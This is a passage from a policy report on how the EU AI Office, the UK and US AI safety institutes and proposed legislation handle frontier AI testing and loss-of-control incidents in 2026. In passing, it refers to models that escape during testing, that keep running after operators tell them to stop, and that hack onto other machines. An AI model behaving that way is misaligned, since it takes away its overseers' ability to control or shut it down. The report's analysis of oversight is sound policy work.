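3. **Require changes.** The Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Impose a fine.** A company that refuses risks paying up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

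Suppliers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk it has missed.

However, companies don't need the Office's approval before they launch a model. Ten days would hardly be enough to request documents, evaluate the model and resolve a dispute about what the results mean, so the Commission would probably act after the release. That could still work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off. It would be much less useful for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

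By December 2026, the Commission had held these enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how it would use them against a large American company that resisted.

### Britain's missing statute

In January 2025 the British government said it intended to make the institute a statutory body. That July an MP asked Kyle whether he planned to give it statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied for him without saying yes or no. She said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point of use. In October a peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer.

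Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, because a health regulator knows what the software is for and what harm it could do. It is harder to apply to a model that escapes during testing, before it has any users. After the incidents of summer 2026, the regulator that commented was the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law and said it was monitoring developments closely. That law may not cover a model that ignores a stop command, because the incident may not involve personal data.

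The incidents made ministers more willing to consider a law. In August, according to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan told Reuters that "of course, we will look at" regulation, including forcing companies to submit models for testing before deployment, if it seemed a useful way to keep the public safe. In September peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

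The government chose to amend an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Ministers had carried it over to a new session of Parliament in May (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026), and it was in the House of Lords that autumn. In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the regime could better protect against loss of control, for example by having organisations identify and report near misses.

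The UK government tabled an amendment on 19 October, and accounts of it differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, the law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model.

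Even the broad reading would not give the institute a veto over releases. The details depend on secondary legislation, which ministers will write after consulting the industry. Smith wrote on 24 October, when the bill was at its last substantive stage for amendments, and complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause.

Pressure for a wider law has continued. The Commons committee's report of 18 November lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to require access to models, make companies report incidents or halt deployment. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. On the BBC the next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government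 resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Reynolds's position leaves Britain without a bill for compulsory testing, nearly two years after ministers said they would put the institute on a statutory footing. The position isn't strictly a reversal, because Narayan had promised only to consider regulation. The government's immediate priority is its planned G20 agreement.

### How the American institute lost its public voice

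In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing its assessments of frontier models. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two of the president's senior technology officials to question the decision and ask them to let the institute publish its research as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that the institute's findings help other researchers, and pointed out that its public reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from insecure Chinese models.

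Budd did not object to the National Security Agency's new role in testing, and thought the two bodies could work together. But he said the June executive order creates a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and lets the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If the second copy in the hypothetical case had hacked its way onto another machine, officials might treat the result as classified.

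The case for keeping some results secret is reasonable, because a detailed report on how well a model hacks could help an attacker choose which model to use. The case is weaker when the finding is only that a model carries on after its operators tell it to stop. Other developers and customers need to know that, and an institute could publish how often it happens without revealing the method the model used.

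The institute also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce Department official as saying Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over in the meantime, and in November the institute still had no permanent director. In May the department also removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

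This shows that an institute that exists by a minister's decision has little protection. It doesn't prove that the administration wanted to hide findings about loss of control, since the administration was also arguing internally about export controls and about which agency should lead.

Two bills would give it a firmer basis:

- **The AI Security and Innovation Act**, which the House science committee advanced in June 2026, would write the institute's existing work into law. It would authorise $20 million, the most that a House procedural rule allowed, and order a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and have more powers.
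- **The Great American AI Act**, which existed only as a discussion draft that summer, would authorise $100 million and move the institute out of NIST. It would also have the institute license independent auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one, but would not have to follow its recommendations.

As Transformer describes them, neither bill would let the institute block a release. A statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the institute, and the job security might attract better candidates. It wouldn't necessarily prevent another halt on publishing, because an administration could still control what the institute publishes. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the institute to publish its findings, or at least report them to congressional committees.

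### The case for staying voluntary

Defenders of voluntary testing say companies show more to a partner than to a regulator, and show it sooner. Narayan said in August that it was "really, really unique" for Britain to see frontier models before release, and that he thought only the United States could do the same. The British record mostly supports the defenders' claim. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute's pre-release work has found dozens of vulnerabilities.

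OpenAI has continued to cooperate with the institute despite embarrassing findings about one of its models. The institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks in September 2026, and by December it had tested the company's next model. It also published an account of its own July incident a week after shutting down the runs, which is probably sooner than a regulator facing a possible court case would have done.

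Reynolds mainly argued that if Britain alone made testing compulsory, the American and Chinese companies that build nearly all frontier models might release them late in Britain or not at all. British organisations would then lack the tools they need to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures suggest that the problem Reynolds raises is real but modest. Britain had no compulsory testing, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, and the AI Act may not account for all of that difference. But a count of releases can mislead, because losing the best model for a month might matter more than losing ten minor ones.

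### The case for legal powers

Critics of the voluntary system say that access can disappear overnight, as it did in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

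The institute regained access after 17 days. Narayan attributed this to talks with the companies and the American government, held at a country house in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. The institute was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign that the Trump administration was softening towards international safety work.

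The episode supports the critics' conclusion better than their explanation. The institute lost access at a foreign government's request, and there is no sign that the companies had stopped trusting the testers. A British law might not have helped much, because a company could have obeyed it and still pleased the White House by delaying its British release. The EU has more leverage because few companies would want to give up a market of that size.

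Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that the institute should rely less on early access. They point to Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. Inspect would keep the institute useful during a dispute, but nobody can use it to find out whether a model will obey a stop command without access to that model.

The critics have a stronger case when they warn that institutes can be silenced. The American institute had the expertise to test models but lost permission to publish the results. Britain has no equivalent case, and in November Burnham had his institute publish its worrying letter to him, but a later prime minister could choose to keep such a letter private. Legal powers alone don't solve this, since the AI Office is part of the Commission and could also come under political pressure to withhold its findings.

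Both sides concentrate on the release of models, which is an odd emphasis for loss of control after the July attacks. Of the ten gaps in the law that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies, the one covering the training, containment and internal use of models is probably the most important for this risk. Closing it would require giving inspectors access to systems that companies have not yet offered to anyone.

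A duty to report incidents would be a smaller step, and governments seem readier to take it. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but federal guidance on control incidents, issued a week later, was voluntary. Britain is considering near-miss reports under its cyber bill. With such a duty, an institute would no longer depend on a company's goodwill to learn that an agent had escaped, though the duty wouldn't let it stop anything.
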